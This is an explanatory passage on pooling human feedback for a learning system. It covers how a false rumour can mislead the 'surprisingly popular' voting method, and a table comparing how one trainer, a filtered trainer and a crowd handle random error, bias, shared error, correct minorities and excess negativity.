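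A new false rumour can make the method fail. Suppose 10% of raters believe the rumour and expect 30% of people to agree with them, while the other raters have barely heard of it and expect 2% to believe it. The average prediction is about 5%, below the actual 10%, so the rumour is surprisingly popular and the method chooses it over the correct majority answer.

The method is consistent with the earlier result that votes alone can't show who is wrong, because the predictions are a second kind of evidence. Collecting them takes extra time, and ordinary preference datasets don't contain them. The method is poorly suited to matters of taste, since an unexpectedly popular style isn't more correct than any other.

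### One trainer, a filter and a crowd

The following comparison assumes that nobody checks the feedback against an outside standard. The crowd's votes count equally unless the table mentions another method.

| | One trainer | One trainer with a consistency filter | Pooled crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random error** | Shrinks if she judges the same case repeatedly | The filter removes many slips | Shrinks as the crowd grows, if errors are independent |
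| **Individual bias** | Passes into what the learner learns | Stays, and may gain weight | Other raters usually outvote it, and reliability weighting can reduce it further |
| **Shared error** | Present if she is one of the many who make it | Stays if she makes it consistently | Stays, and looks more certain as the crowd grows |
| **Correct minority** | Her occasional correct verdicts limit how far the learner trusts her usual mistake | The filter tends to drop those verdicts | A majority vote overrules it, but surprisingly popular voting may recover it |
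| **Excess negativity** | Cancels in comparisons, but can distort behaviour if the learner treats feedback as reward and can end a task early | Stays, because uniform harshness creates no contradictions | Evens out if other raters are lenient, but stays if most are harsh |
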